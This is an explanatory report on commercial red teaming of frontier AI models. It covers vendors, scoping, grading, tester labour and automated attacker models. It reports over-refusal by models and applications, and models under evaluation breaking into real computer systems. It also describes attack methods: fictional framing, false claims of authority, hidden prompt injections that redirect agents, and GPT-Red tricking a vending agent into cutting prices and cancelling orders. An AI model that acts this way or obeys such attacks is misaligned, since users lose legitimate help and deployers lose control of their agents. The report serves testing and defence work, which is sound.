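# Commercial red teaming of frontier AI models by human experts and attacking models

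## What is tested, who sells the testing and who buys it

Red teaming means trying to make an AI model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can measure and fix the failures. The term comes from computer security, where a red team plays the attacker against a client's systems. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, do some of this work themselves and hire outside firms for some of it. The firms supply human experts, language models that write attacks, or both. They report where the model broke its developer's rules and, increasingly, where it refused requests that the rules allow.

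### Two ways to fail a policy

A safety policy is the developer's written rules on what a model may and may not help with, and a response that breaks those rules is called a violation. Steve Kelling, who directs red teaming at the data and testing company Scale AI, describes the work as trying "to get the model to break its own policy".

An AI homework tutor might have a policy that forbids giving finished answers. If a pupil pastes in an equation and the tutor solves it, that is a violation. If the tutor refuses, but gives the solution when the pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads it aloud, the request for the play is a jailbreak, an input or conversation built to make a model give help that its policy forbids. A jailbreak is universal if it works across most forbidden requests in a domain, for example if the same play also produces finished essays, translations and solutions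 to chemistry problems. If the tutor won't explain what a quadratic equation is, it has over-refused, which means refusing a request that the policy allows or needlessly weakening the answer. A count of violations doesn't measure over-refusal, so a tutor that answers nothing would get a perfect score.

When Anthropic put its model Claude Fable 5 back on the market in July 2026, it published the categories its safeguards use for cybersecurity requests. Ransomware is prohibited. Writing exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, is high-risk dual use because both hired security testers and criminals do it, and the safeguards aim to block that too. Testing encryption protocols for research is low-risk dual use. Debugging, log analysis and security training are benign. Anthropic wants benign requests to go through, but it knowingly blocks a large fraction of the low-risk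 dual-use ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this "safety margin" lets fewer dangerous requests through, because a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. The company had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Three days after Fable 5 launched on June 9, the US government put export controls on it after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic suspended access for all users and then tested whether other models could produce the same demonstration. Every model it tried could, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The jailbreak therefore gave little uplift, the field's word for how much closer a response brings a user to causing harm than that user could get without it. Anthropic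 was judging its own product, but it reports that CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre (CAISI until a renaming in 2026), tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did.

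Vendors have started to treat refusals of legitimate requests as a finding. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a guide from Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) count such refusals as failures, reasoning that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. Their colleague Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, complains that the field spent years measuring harmful compliance and mostly ignored unwarranted refusals.

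### The model and the layers around it

Safeguards are all the layers that prevent misuse. Refusal training sits inside the model: the developer trains it to recognise and decline forbidden requests. Classifiers sit around it. These are separate, usually smaller models that read the user's input or the model's output and block or reroute whatever they judge dangerous. When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers in its place, so anyone who claims a jailbreak of such a product has to establish which model wrote the answer. (SecurityWeek reported one such claim, which Anthropic disputed, in the week of the launch.)

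The outer layers of safeguards are monitoring and action against accounts. OpenAI uses both automated and human review to decide whether to act against a user, and weighs severity and repeat behaviour. Some customers are exempt from some safeguards. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic described giving manually vetted users a model whose output the classifiers do not restrict.

A test of the bare model can give a very different result from a test of the deployed product. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model, which is a neural network, from the product, which is an application built on it, and the system, which is the product together with its monitoring, staff and users. An attack that needs hundreds of open attempts may succeed against the model but fail against the system, because the company can ban the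 account or fix the vulnerability first. In a test of the whole system, a strong classifier can hide the fact that the model is bad at refusing harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues want testers to try each safeguard alone as well as in place.

An open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, has the outer layers only if whoever runs it adds them, and a little further training is generally enough to stop it from refusing. Oathout and colleagues tested models on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model produced violations 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the two best stayed below 1%.

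Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, set out what a developer gains and loses with each version it might give to outsiders:

| Version under test | What testers can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot without safeguards | First signs of the model's capabilities and its base level of risk | How the product will behave; also some capability, since such snapshots are harder to use |
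| Pre-release model with partial safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses | The safety of the version that users will get |
| Pre-release model with model-level and system-level safeguards | Whether some of the outer layers hold | Possibly enforcement and the response to detected misuse |
| Released product | Everything a user meets, enforcement included | The chance to act before users have access |

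A developer can give testers several versions of a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers versions ranging from one with no safeguards to one with full safeguards, so that they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each added defence. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, says "we red team the whole deployment" in a quote on *AI Security & Safety*, a page on the website of HackerOne, a supplier.

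Most results are attack success rates, meaning the share of attacks that produce a violation under a stated judge and number of attempts. The judge decides whether a response counts as a violation, and may be a person or a language model, called a judge model. An attacker model is a language model that writes, varies or continues the attacks. A single-turn attack is one prompt, while a multi-turn attack spreads over several messages. According to Wang and colleagues, models trained to withstand single-turn attacks remain highly vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

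The test conditions matter as much as the percentage. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security firm Gray Swan, lists a 6.2% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon within one attempt at biological misuse. Wang and colleagues give the example of a red team that tries only one jailbreak, which works, and reports a failure rate of 100%. If the team also tries 99 jailbreaks that do not work, it will report 1% for the same model with the same vulnerability.

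### Origins, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers for its frontier releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The DALL-E 2 testers found that "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. In August 2022 the company began recruiting red teamers for GPT-4. *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that OpenAI recruited 41 people, with backgrounds from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education.

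Microsoft, which wanted GPT-4 for its search chatbot Bing Chat, did its own red teaming. More than 20 of its specialists tested the raw model, and more than 50 later tested the chatbot with safeguards in place. In the later round, they started from a list of known risks and still found new ones, which was early evidence that a product needs to be tested separately from its underlying model.

Attacker models date from the same period. DeepMind researchers had one language model write questions for a chatbot version of the company's Gopher model, and used a scoring model to pick out the harmful replies. The model wrote about 500,000 questions, which drew offensive replies at least as well as questions people had written in earlier work.

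Anthropic worked with biosecurity specialists for more than 150 hours over six months. The specialists learned to jailbreak its model through a secure interface without the public version's monitoring and enforcement. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that models could sometimes produce expert-level knowledge useful to an attacker, an effect the company thought "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Anthropic added that the work requires partnerships with trusted third parties because such findings are sensitive.

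Within weeks, Scale AI's *Test and Evaluation Vision* (August 2023) quoted that remark to promote a new product that combined model evaluation, monitoring, and red teaming by experts and automated methods. Scale also provided the platform for a public red-teaming event at DEF CON 31, the 2023 hacker convention. On November 8 it announced a research lab in *SEAL* (2023), which lists model-assisted red teaming and automated rating among the lab's projects. According to the same announcement, developers typically wrote their safety guidelines in-house, and many had Scale's experts apply them. Scale found this slow and inconsistent, with companies duplicating one another's rules in slightly different words.

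### Why people and attacker models work together

Human red teamers and automated systems differ in cost and in what they miss. Toloka's 2026 guide *LLM red teaming* estimates that a human can produce perhaps a few hundred attacks a week and an automated system hundreds of thousands a day. The automated system can also repeat the same attacks after every update to check whether an old vulnerability has returned. But Toloka says automated systems miss some categories of attack, struggle with conversations that build up context over many messages, and produce a lot of noise that people have to sort. It recommends that people discover new types of attack and machines produce thousands of variations on them. Toloka sells access to human experts, so it has a stake in the view that machines lack creativity.

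OpenAI has worked in much the same way, though. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it tested DALL-E 3 by using red teamers' prompts as seeds and having GPT-4 write more of them, which gave it a test it could rerun. They also note that as models improve, human red teamers need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is and must work harder to get a jailbreak at all.

### The sellers

Some sellers began as suppliers of training data. Scale AI and Toloka already paid large numbers of people to write and grade text for AI developers, and red teaming uses similar labour. Scale AI advertises thousands of trained red teamers and its own collections of adversarial prompts. Toloka's *AI Safety & Red Teaming* offers more than 10,000 attacks a week in over 40 languages. It describes a two-week job for a large technology company in which Toloka tested a video generator with 2,000 prompts across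 40 categories of harm, and 10% of the prompts exposed major violations. Toloka calls itself a managed service, in which the vendor plans the test, supplies the testers, grades the results and writes the report.

HackerOne started with bug bounties, programmes in which a company pays independent researchers for each security flaw they report. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs on its platform and rewards universal jailbreaks that extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, rather than narrow jailbreaks that depend on the specifics of one question. HackerOne also sells planned tests with a fixed scope, and its *AI Red Teaming* lists frontier developers among the customers. Anthropic uses both open programmes and small expert teams because, in its experience, a bounty brings in many varied reports, while specialists find subtle attacks that require deep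 technical knowledge.

Other sellers were founded to work on AI security. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University started one of them, Gray Swan, which runs public red teaming contests in an online Arena. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a new version in October with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* reports a crowd of over 23,000 red teamers. According to its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the firm also offers developers private testing by the contests' top performers and an attacker model trained on strategies from the Arena.

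Irregular specialises in testing cyber capabilities. It places models in scenarios and measures how well they can hack, rather than whether they obey a policy. Its tests became notorious in 2026, when models under evaluation broke into real computer systems.

Non-profits do similar work. FAR.AI, for instance, tests developers' models before and after release. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and their safeguards.

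Larger companies have been buying specialist testing companies. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists Promptfoo, a widely used open-source testing tool, as part of OpenAI, and the vendor SPLX as part of the security company Zscaler. A model developer can now own a tool that others use to test its models.

### The buyers

The frontier developers are the best-known customers, and they often share suppliers. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as clients of Irregular, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) adds Google. Amazon's Nova team worked with Chatterbox Labs, a testing firm that now belongs to Red Hat. These developers buy tests of their own models, partly to find vulnerabilities to fix and partly to have results to publish.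 Gray Swan promises findings rigorous enough to cite in a model card, the document a developer issues with a release.

Ordinary businesses buy red teaming for the applications they build on frontier models, and their concerns are narrower. Kelling gives the example of a bank, which worries more about its chatbot giving regulated financial advice than producing hate speech, but needs to test for both. Angela Kheir, who works with Kelling at Scale, says many clients use the results to decide whether to launch. She also sees many enterprise applications that refuse questions they should answer.

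Governments pay for outside testing and also do their own. A team of researchers at UK AISI looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, an arrangement that its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes as voluntary. CAISI does comparable work in the United States. Both bodies also worked with Gray Swan and several developers to publish research from a public contest, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recounts, so a vendor that supplies developers can also do research with governments.

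## How vendors run an engagement, step by step

Outsiders rarely see a commercial red teaming engagement. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of people who develop red teaming methods, used interviews partly because such work in industry often happens in confidential settings. The fullest accounts come from vendors, who publish them to win customers and sometimes contradict themselves. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming*, a sales page, quotes Anthropic researchers on a public challenge that drew more than 300,000 interactions and produced "zero universal jailbreaks". HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same number of interactions but reports that one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, and that Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000.

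Engagements vary widely in size. HackerOne's customer guide, *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, describes a fixed-length project. Toloka's *We red-teamed an AI agent in 4 hours* describes a test that cost $720, while its *AI agents under attack* covers a far larger one for a frontier developer.

| | HackerOne, standard project | Toloka, small job | Toloka, job for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
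| Target | Any models and systems the customer puts in scope | Office assistant that can search documents, send email and handle support tickets | Unreleased agent that operates a computer |
| Length | About a week of scoping, 15 or 30 days of attacks, about a week of reporting | Half an hour of set-up, about 4 hours of attacks | No published figure |
| Size of the test | Objectives agreed with the customer | 8 attack categories, at least 3 attempts in each | Over 1,200 test cases in more than 40 risk categories |
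| What the customer receives | Report on failures and successful jailbreaks, with recommended fixes | Every prompt and response, with an explanation of what worked | Documented vulnerabilities, plus the environments and scripts to run the tests again |

### Scoping and the threat model

HackerOne assigns each customer a solutions architect, who runs a workshop to write a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, how they would do it and what damage would follow. The architect asks for the customer's "nightmare scenarios" and turns them into objectives for testers, such as making a chatbot reveal somebody else's data. The customer also sets some parts of the system off limits and provides architecture diagrams, a description of known safeguards and sample prompts. This saves the testers from spending paid days working out how the product fits together. A real attacker would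 have to do that work, so the test can show that a weakness exists but not how soon an outsider would find it.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, asks companies for more detailed threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerability, the technique, the stage of the attack and the likely impact, and that identify the bottlenecks where help from an AI model would matter most. HackerOne's guidance starts from the bad outcome and can leave the attacker unspecified. That works better for a leak of customer data, which is bad whoever causes it, than for misuse, where an answer that is useless to a state hacking team may be a real help to a teenager.

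In the small Toloka job, software did most of the scoping. Toloka's staff entered the assistant's web address, its tools and the kinds of data it could access. An AI system then produced the eight attack categories, the success criteria, the testers' instructions and the testing interface. The staff approved the result and attacked two categories themselves to settle what would count as a success.

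Scoping is also part of selling. Scale AI has advertised for someone to manage its partnerships with frontier developers, scope new engagements and grow accounts "from one-off projects into ongoing scope". The job covers jailbreaks, misuse of agents, cybersecurity, political bias and self-harm, among other subjects. According to another posting of the job, Teal's *Strategic Projects Lead, Red Team*, this person must also make sure that scope, staff and timetable match before Scale commits to anything.

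### The taxonomy and the scoring rules

Scale's guide to testing for cyber misuse, published in November 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of how a vendor decides what counts as a failure. Oathout and colleagues want two written standards in place before testing begins. The first is a taxonomy, a list of what to test. Scale's covers eight kinds of attacker capability, including reconnaissance (finding out what a target runs), exploitation and data theft. It also lists 20 adversarial tactics, or ways of getting a model to cooperate. Pairing each capability with each tactic gives 160 combinations, so a team can see which ones it has neglected.

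The second standard is a scoring framework meant to stop reviewers from reaching different verdicts on the same conversation. Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. The first is for how harmful the prompt is, and they assign it before reading the response, because a prompt looks more malicious in hindsight when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless.

The graders then score capability uplift by asking what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. Finished code gives more uplift than an explanation because the user only has to choose a target, rather than write the code as well.

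The two scores together determine whether a finding is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less help the model has to give to fail. If a user asks a defensive question, the model can fail by providing working attack code, but if the user names a victim, describing a method is enough. Suppose a model writes a working scanner, a program that searches for security weaknesses. Scale records a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one for the same program if the user named a target.

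Helping someone check their own code still counts as a failure, because the user can later point a working scanner at someone else's system. Scale lowers the severity of the finding when the purpose is innocent, but doesn't drop it. Cover stories don't lower the severity. If a user wraps a request in fiction or claims to be a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems), graders score what the request actually asks for. Graders can't verify either claim, but a claim to own the code changes the task, while a job title changes only who is supposedly asking.

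Developers may prohibit different things. Anthropic puts penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties in the high-risk dual-use category, which it expects to block for Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows are acting properly. A model that helps a professional with a penetration test would therefore violate Anthropic's policy, but might comply with the policy of a company that serves vetted security firms. This is why Oathout and colleagues tell teams to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts.

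Scale scores the conversation as a whole because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless. A grader who scored each answer separately could pass three partial answers that together make a working tool. But scoring the whole conversation makes it harder to keep the first score independent of the model's answers. In a multi-turn attack, the user's later messages respond to those answers, so a grader who reads the messages learns something about the answers too.

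Scale's uplift score also leaves out a comparison that other evaluators consider essential. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking what risk a model adds compared with the tools an attacker already has. Scale instead asks what the user still lacks after reading the response. The jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 would score high on Scale's measure because it gave the user exploit code, but low on CSIS's because other models could write the same code. Scale's question is easier to grade because the grader needs only the conversation, not a survey of what other models and public sources would provide.

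The framework also has to catch excessive caution. Graders who scored by topic would want a model to refuse both a request to explain ransomware and a request for working ransomware, or to allow both. Scale's testers therefore write four versions of a request on a single topic, at different levels of risk, and check whether the model becomes more careful as the danger increases. Port scanning, which finds open entry points on a network, would suit the exercise. The four prompts could ask how a scan works, how to scan the user's own office, how to hide a scan from a network's owner, and how to scan a hospital. A model that refuses all four is reacting to the topic, and one that helps with all four is ignoring the risk. If it refuses the office scan but helps with the hidden one, it is responding to something other than harm, perhaps the choice of words. Testers apply the same principle when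 they measure over-refusal with larger sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Scale's run of 1,849 prompts

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on its cyber misuse set of 1,849 human-written prompts, which covered the eight capabilities and the 20 tactics. A judge model recorded a violation when a response was both oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model had a violation rate of 44%. Every closed frontier model was under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

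The run was much simpler than the method that Oathout and colleagues recommend. It included no multi-turn attacks. The judge gave a yes or no, so the 44% doesn't separate critical findings from medium ones. They also advise teams to test a model as an agent that writes and runs code, and to have cyber experts judge what it builds, whereas this run scored responses to single prompts. The run couldn't detect over-refusal because every prompt was an attempt at misuse.

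Even so, judge error probably doesn't explain the gap between 44% and less than 1%, because the judge model would have had to misread hundreds of answers from one model and almost none from another. Scale concludes that a frontier model protects no one by refusing to tell a developer how a port scanner works, since an attacker will turn to a more permissive model. The figures do show that attackers can get help elsewhere with many of these requests. They don't show that the open model's answers are as good as those a stronger closed model would give if it complied, and the quality of the help could matter a great deal for a hard attack.

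### The testers

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a model ranking that the company retired in January 2025, describes in detail how Scale picked its testers. Ten full-time red teamers wrote the ranking's 1,000 prompts. Each had passed three rounds of interviews with experienced people from the industry. The process included take-home quizzes and a live exercise in getting harmful answers from open models. The testers' backgrounds included chemistry, medical research, rhetorical theory, special education, music education, photography and running a small business. Scale wanted creative people who approached models in different ways, some technical and some emotional, and who disagreed about how a model should handle politics, sex and violence.

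Scale coached the ten testers in attack methods and had them practise mainly on three models, two of which appeared in the ranking in some form. It acknowledged that this could have helped or hurt those two models' results, because the models might have learned from earlier attacks or the testers might have learned the models' particular weaknesses. To limit these effects, the testers warmed up with 212 practice prompts against products outside the ranking, and they wrote 91.5% of the final prompts without aiming at any specific model. A colleague who had seen none of the responses chose which prompts to use.

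That process produced a team of ten people, far fewer than the thousands Scale AI advertises. HackerOne picks testers for each job from a community of over a thousand AI-focused researchers, based on their skills and any demographic or geographical requirements the customer has. Toloka advises rotating testers, because people who attack the same system repeatedly develop blind spots. It also warns that a team will miss attacks in languages its members don't speak.

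Headcounts in sales material may include everyone eligible for a job, not just those who worked on it. Toloka begins its account of the $720 job with 302 security specialists, then explains that 302 people matched its filters for language and expertise. If all of them had taken part, the fee would have come to less than $2.40 each. Toloka guarantees three attempts in each of eight categories, or 24 prompts.

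Published pay runs from about $50 to $111 an hour. Mercor, which recruits contractors for AI developers, advertises $70 to $84 in *AI Safety Red Teamer* for remote work in Europe and the United States. Its *AI Red Team* (2025) advertisement offered $54 to $111, although it was for novices. Trajectory Labs offered $50 to $80 for two months of full-time work attacking a leading developer's unreleased products. Not all of these jobs involve forbidden requests. Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist* advertisement offers $60 to $90 for designing long tasks that expose where a model looks competent but is wrong.

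The hourly rates look generous next to most data work, but the jobs are insecure. Mercor hires the specialists as independent contractors, pays them weekly and can end a project early. In another advertisement, Mercor adjusts pay to the expertise required and the sensitivity of the material, and mentions psychology, acting and writing as useful backgrounds. July AI's *AI Red Teamer* also seeks writers and storytellers. The work is more regimented than these descriptions suggest. Mercor's *AI Security Analyst* (2026) requires testers to follow taxonomies and playbooks, and to label and classify each failure.

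Other testers earn money only when they succeed. HackerOne recommends that customers pay at least $3,000 to $5,000 for a critical finding and $200 to $500 for a minor one, with higher rewards for a system that others have already tested thoroughly. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five of its biological questions, and put every prompt, response and finding under a non-disclosure agreement. A tester who spends a month on a well-defended model under such terms may earn nothing and may be unable to publish what they learned.

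The work can also take a psychological toll on testers, who spend their days coaxing out material that most people would avoid and often have to grade it afterwards. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on these effects, but it cites one study in which red teamers, content moderators and data labellers faced similar difficulties. It also identifies a strain peculiar to red teaming, which is that a good tester has to think like an antagonist. Unlike moderators, who read what others wrote, red teamers have to imagine the abuse and type it themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) also ties the harm to playing the adversary, and looks for remedies in professions with comparable demands, including acting and conflict photography.

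Stronger evidence comes from content moderation. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) used clinical diagnostic interviews to study an international group of contractors and a group of moderators in the United States, whom it compared with technical support and data-labelling workers. It documents potential harm to moderators' mental health and warns that repeated exposure, pressure from employers and poor support could harm red teamers in the same way. That inference is reasonable, but the study did not measure harm to red teamers.

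*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) studied red teamers from groups targeted by stereotypes. It warns that distress may surface only after a session has ended, and recommends long-term follow-up care. Short contracts make such care difficult, because a tester whose project ends early may no longer have an employer when the distress appears. The study also cites a finding from image moderation that vendors could apply cheaply. Showing images in grey reduces the burden on viewers without impairing their judgement, while heavy blurring makes the risk harder to assess. Mercor's advertisement for novices promises "wellness support" for work in sensitive domains.

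Complaints about working conditions give some idea of the bottom of the market, though they concern data workers in general. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes low wages, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protections among data workers in the United States. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe over Outlier, Scale's platform for freelancers. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people at work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to a Reuters report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November,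 according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

### Access and the attack period

Vendors get access to the system in different ways. HackerOne asks the customer for a separate copy that behaves like the real product, with test accounts or API keys (credentials that let a program send requests directly to the model). It also asks the customer to change the model as little as possible during the test, so that testers can reproduce what they find. In the small Toloka job, testers used the assistant's ordinary web address and saw only what any user would see. Anthropic gives its bounty hunters a free version of its most advanced model with the live classifiers attached. OpenAI's biological bounty covered GPT-5.5 in only one application, Codex Desktop.

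An agent that can take actions needs to be tested where those actions can do no harm. For the frontier developer's computer-using agent, Toloka built offline imitations of social media, news sites, financial dashboards and coding forums, covering more than 25 uses. The agent had the browsers and spreadsheets it would have in real life, but a dangerous action could not affect anything outside the sandbox. Toloka tested whether the agent would leak information by mistake, obey a user who asked for something harmful, or follow a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. In one test, a user asks for information from a website, and the page contains invisible text meant to send the agent to a malicious site.

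One attack in the small job shows why a single attempt per category isn't enough. The office assistant refused a tester's request for confidential material but named the document that held it. The tester then claimed authority and asked the assistant to verify what the document contained, and it complied. If the tester had stopped after the first prompt, the assistant would have passed. Toloka says single-shot testing is a common fault when companies test their own systems, and its minimum of three attempts is a modest remedy. Longer prompts also helped Scale's ten red teamers. Their prompts averaged 290 characters, but those between 1,000 and 1,999 characters tended to work best against the models of 2024. The longest were often fictional scenes, which take space to set up.

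HackerOne's attack period lasts weeks, and the solutions architect stays involved throughout, answering testers' questions and helping to judge reports where the harm is a matter of opinion. In every engagement, attacking agents also try prompt injections against the customer's documents, tools and workflows, and human researchers confirm what they find. Security bounties usually reward only the first person to report a flaw, but different prompts may produce the same forbidden output. To encourage variety, HackerOne sets "flags", which are specific outputs that testers try to trigger, and pays a fixed sum for each new way of triggering one. Its example is $250 for getting an image model to show blood.

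### Grading and severity

For its 2024 ranking, Scale used human graders for every response. One annotator rated the response and explained the rating, which a second annotator reviewed. Responses that looked harmful went to another group of reviewers. If the harm looked severe, three specialists examined the response independently and had to reach a consensus. One dissenting specialist could keep a response out of the severe category, the only one that counted towards the ranking. This lowers the risk of wrongly recording a severe failure against a developer, but may undercount failures. The testers who wrote the prompts also did the grading, so they knew what each prompt was meant to achieve.

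In later accounts, software does more of the reviewing. For its frontier client, Toloka wrote a script for each test that flagged possible breaches, and cybersecurity experts then reviewed every flagged case. This saves the experts a great deal of time, but they never see a breach that the script misses. In the small job, a language model checked each submission against the success criteria, and Toloka's staff also read every result, which is feasible with a few dozen prompts. HackerOne uses an AI agent called Hai to classify findings, and its solutions architects help review them. Errors by judge models can change a published score considerably.

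Vendors rate severity on different scales. Toloka's guide describes a scale up to 10 that weighs how harmful a failure is, how easily someone could exploit it and how many people it could affect. A score of 8 or more typically blocks a release, while a score of 5 to 7 means the failure should be fixed before wide deployment. Scale AI's grades, P0 to P2, combine the harmfulness of the request with the uplift from the response, so a jailbreak that works once in a thousand attempts could get the same grade as one that works every time, unless the graders account for reliability separately.

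HackerOne's sample severity criteria come from computer security. HackerOne rates using an assistant to change another person's password as critical, and getting it to reveal its own harmless instructions as low. The criteria don't cover how to rank an answer about pathogens. For safety failures, HackerOne suggests flags with a fixed price at each level of severity. Toloka concedes that the industry has no standard yet, so a customer who hires two vendors can't assume that both mean the same thing by "critical".

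### The report and the re-test

Toloka recommends that a report open with a summary for non-engineers, then set out the scope and method, the findings in order of severity, the steps to reproduce each one and the suggested fixes, with the raw material in an appendix. HackerOne maps each finding to public frameworks such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, so that the customer can show the report to auditors. The small Toloka job came with every prompt the testers sent, including the failed ones, which a customer needs to calculate an attack success rate. Toloka observes that developers increasingly publish summaries when they release a model, but keep the details confidential so that attackers can't copy them.

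HackerOne helps with repairs, a stage it lists as "ongoing", but warns that many safety failures require the customer to retrain the model rather than change the code. Toloka's frontier client kept the offline environments and the scripts, so it can rerun all 1,200 tests after each change. The developer needs new attacks to tell whether it has fixed a whole class of failure or only the examples in those tests.

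Scale AI now sells safety training for models as well as testing. Its *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), published on December 1, describes further training that makes Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models, harder to misuse. Some of the risks had no public test, so Scale wrote its own. Each test pairs a request the model should decline with a similar one it should complete, and Scale measured the responses to both before and after the training. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who asks for a summary of public reporting on a chemical plant accident, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. Scale reports that the models kept their general ability and that each round of training took little computing power. Because Scale wrote the tests, trained the models and measured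 the improvement, a customer who wants an independent re-test will need to go to somebody else.

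## How models write and vary attacks

An attacker model works in a loop. It writes an input, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The software running the loop then shows the highest-scoring attempts to the attacker, which uses them to write the next batch. GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI uses on its own models, follows this pattern. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), it drops the attacks that fail and pursues those that work further.

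An attacking model can adapt through search alone or through search and training. During a search, the model stays the same, but its instructions grow to include earlier attempts and their scores. If its developer also uses the scores to train it, the model changes and starts the next job as a better attacker. A search can start immediately, whereas training takes thousands of attempts.

Large models are slow and expensive to query repeatedly, so attackers may practise on a stand-in. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tried each prompt five times on a small open model and kept it only if the judge marked all five answers as harmful. Most of the prompts they kept also worked on the intended targets. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of the AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, then attacked the real agent.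 It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by starting from a model without safety training. But in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an effective attacker from Qwen3-8B, a small open model with ordinary safety training.

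### What people give the attacker

In the simplest arrangement, people write seed attacks and a model generates more from them, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3. The seeds don't have to be effective attacks themselves. Beutel and colleagues took thousands of prompts that human red teamers had written for an older Anthropic dataset and had a language model turn each one into a goal for the attacker and a criterion for the judge. The old prompts would rarely have worked on the target, GPT-4 Turbo, but they covered a wide range of harms, and the attacker could learn through training to write effective ones.

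People can also supply strategies and let a model run the conversation, choosing each message based on the target's last answer. Scale AI took this approach in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025). Hu and colleagues compared it with other methods on HarmBench, a public list of harmful behaviours to elicit, and reported success rates of 97.5% against GPT-4o and 60.5% against Claude 3.5. One strategy can be reused for many requests, but the attacking model starts from what the people supplying the strategies already know.

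Hu and colleagues' own method doesn't use human strategies. Their attacker model receives either a single behaviour to elicit or the text of a safety policy, and writes between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts in one go. Only some of them need to succeed. On HarmBench, where the attacker worked from single behaviours, the method succeeded 99.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, as judged by GPT-4. Both target models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

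Writing attacks from the policy text helps a vendor whose customers prohibit different things. When a policy changes, someone can edit a paragraph instead of commissioning hundreds of new examples. The test is also harder to game than one with a fixed list of attacks. A developer can train a model to refuse every item on such a list, and its score may improve only because it has memorised them.

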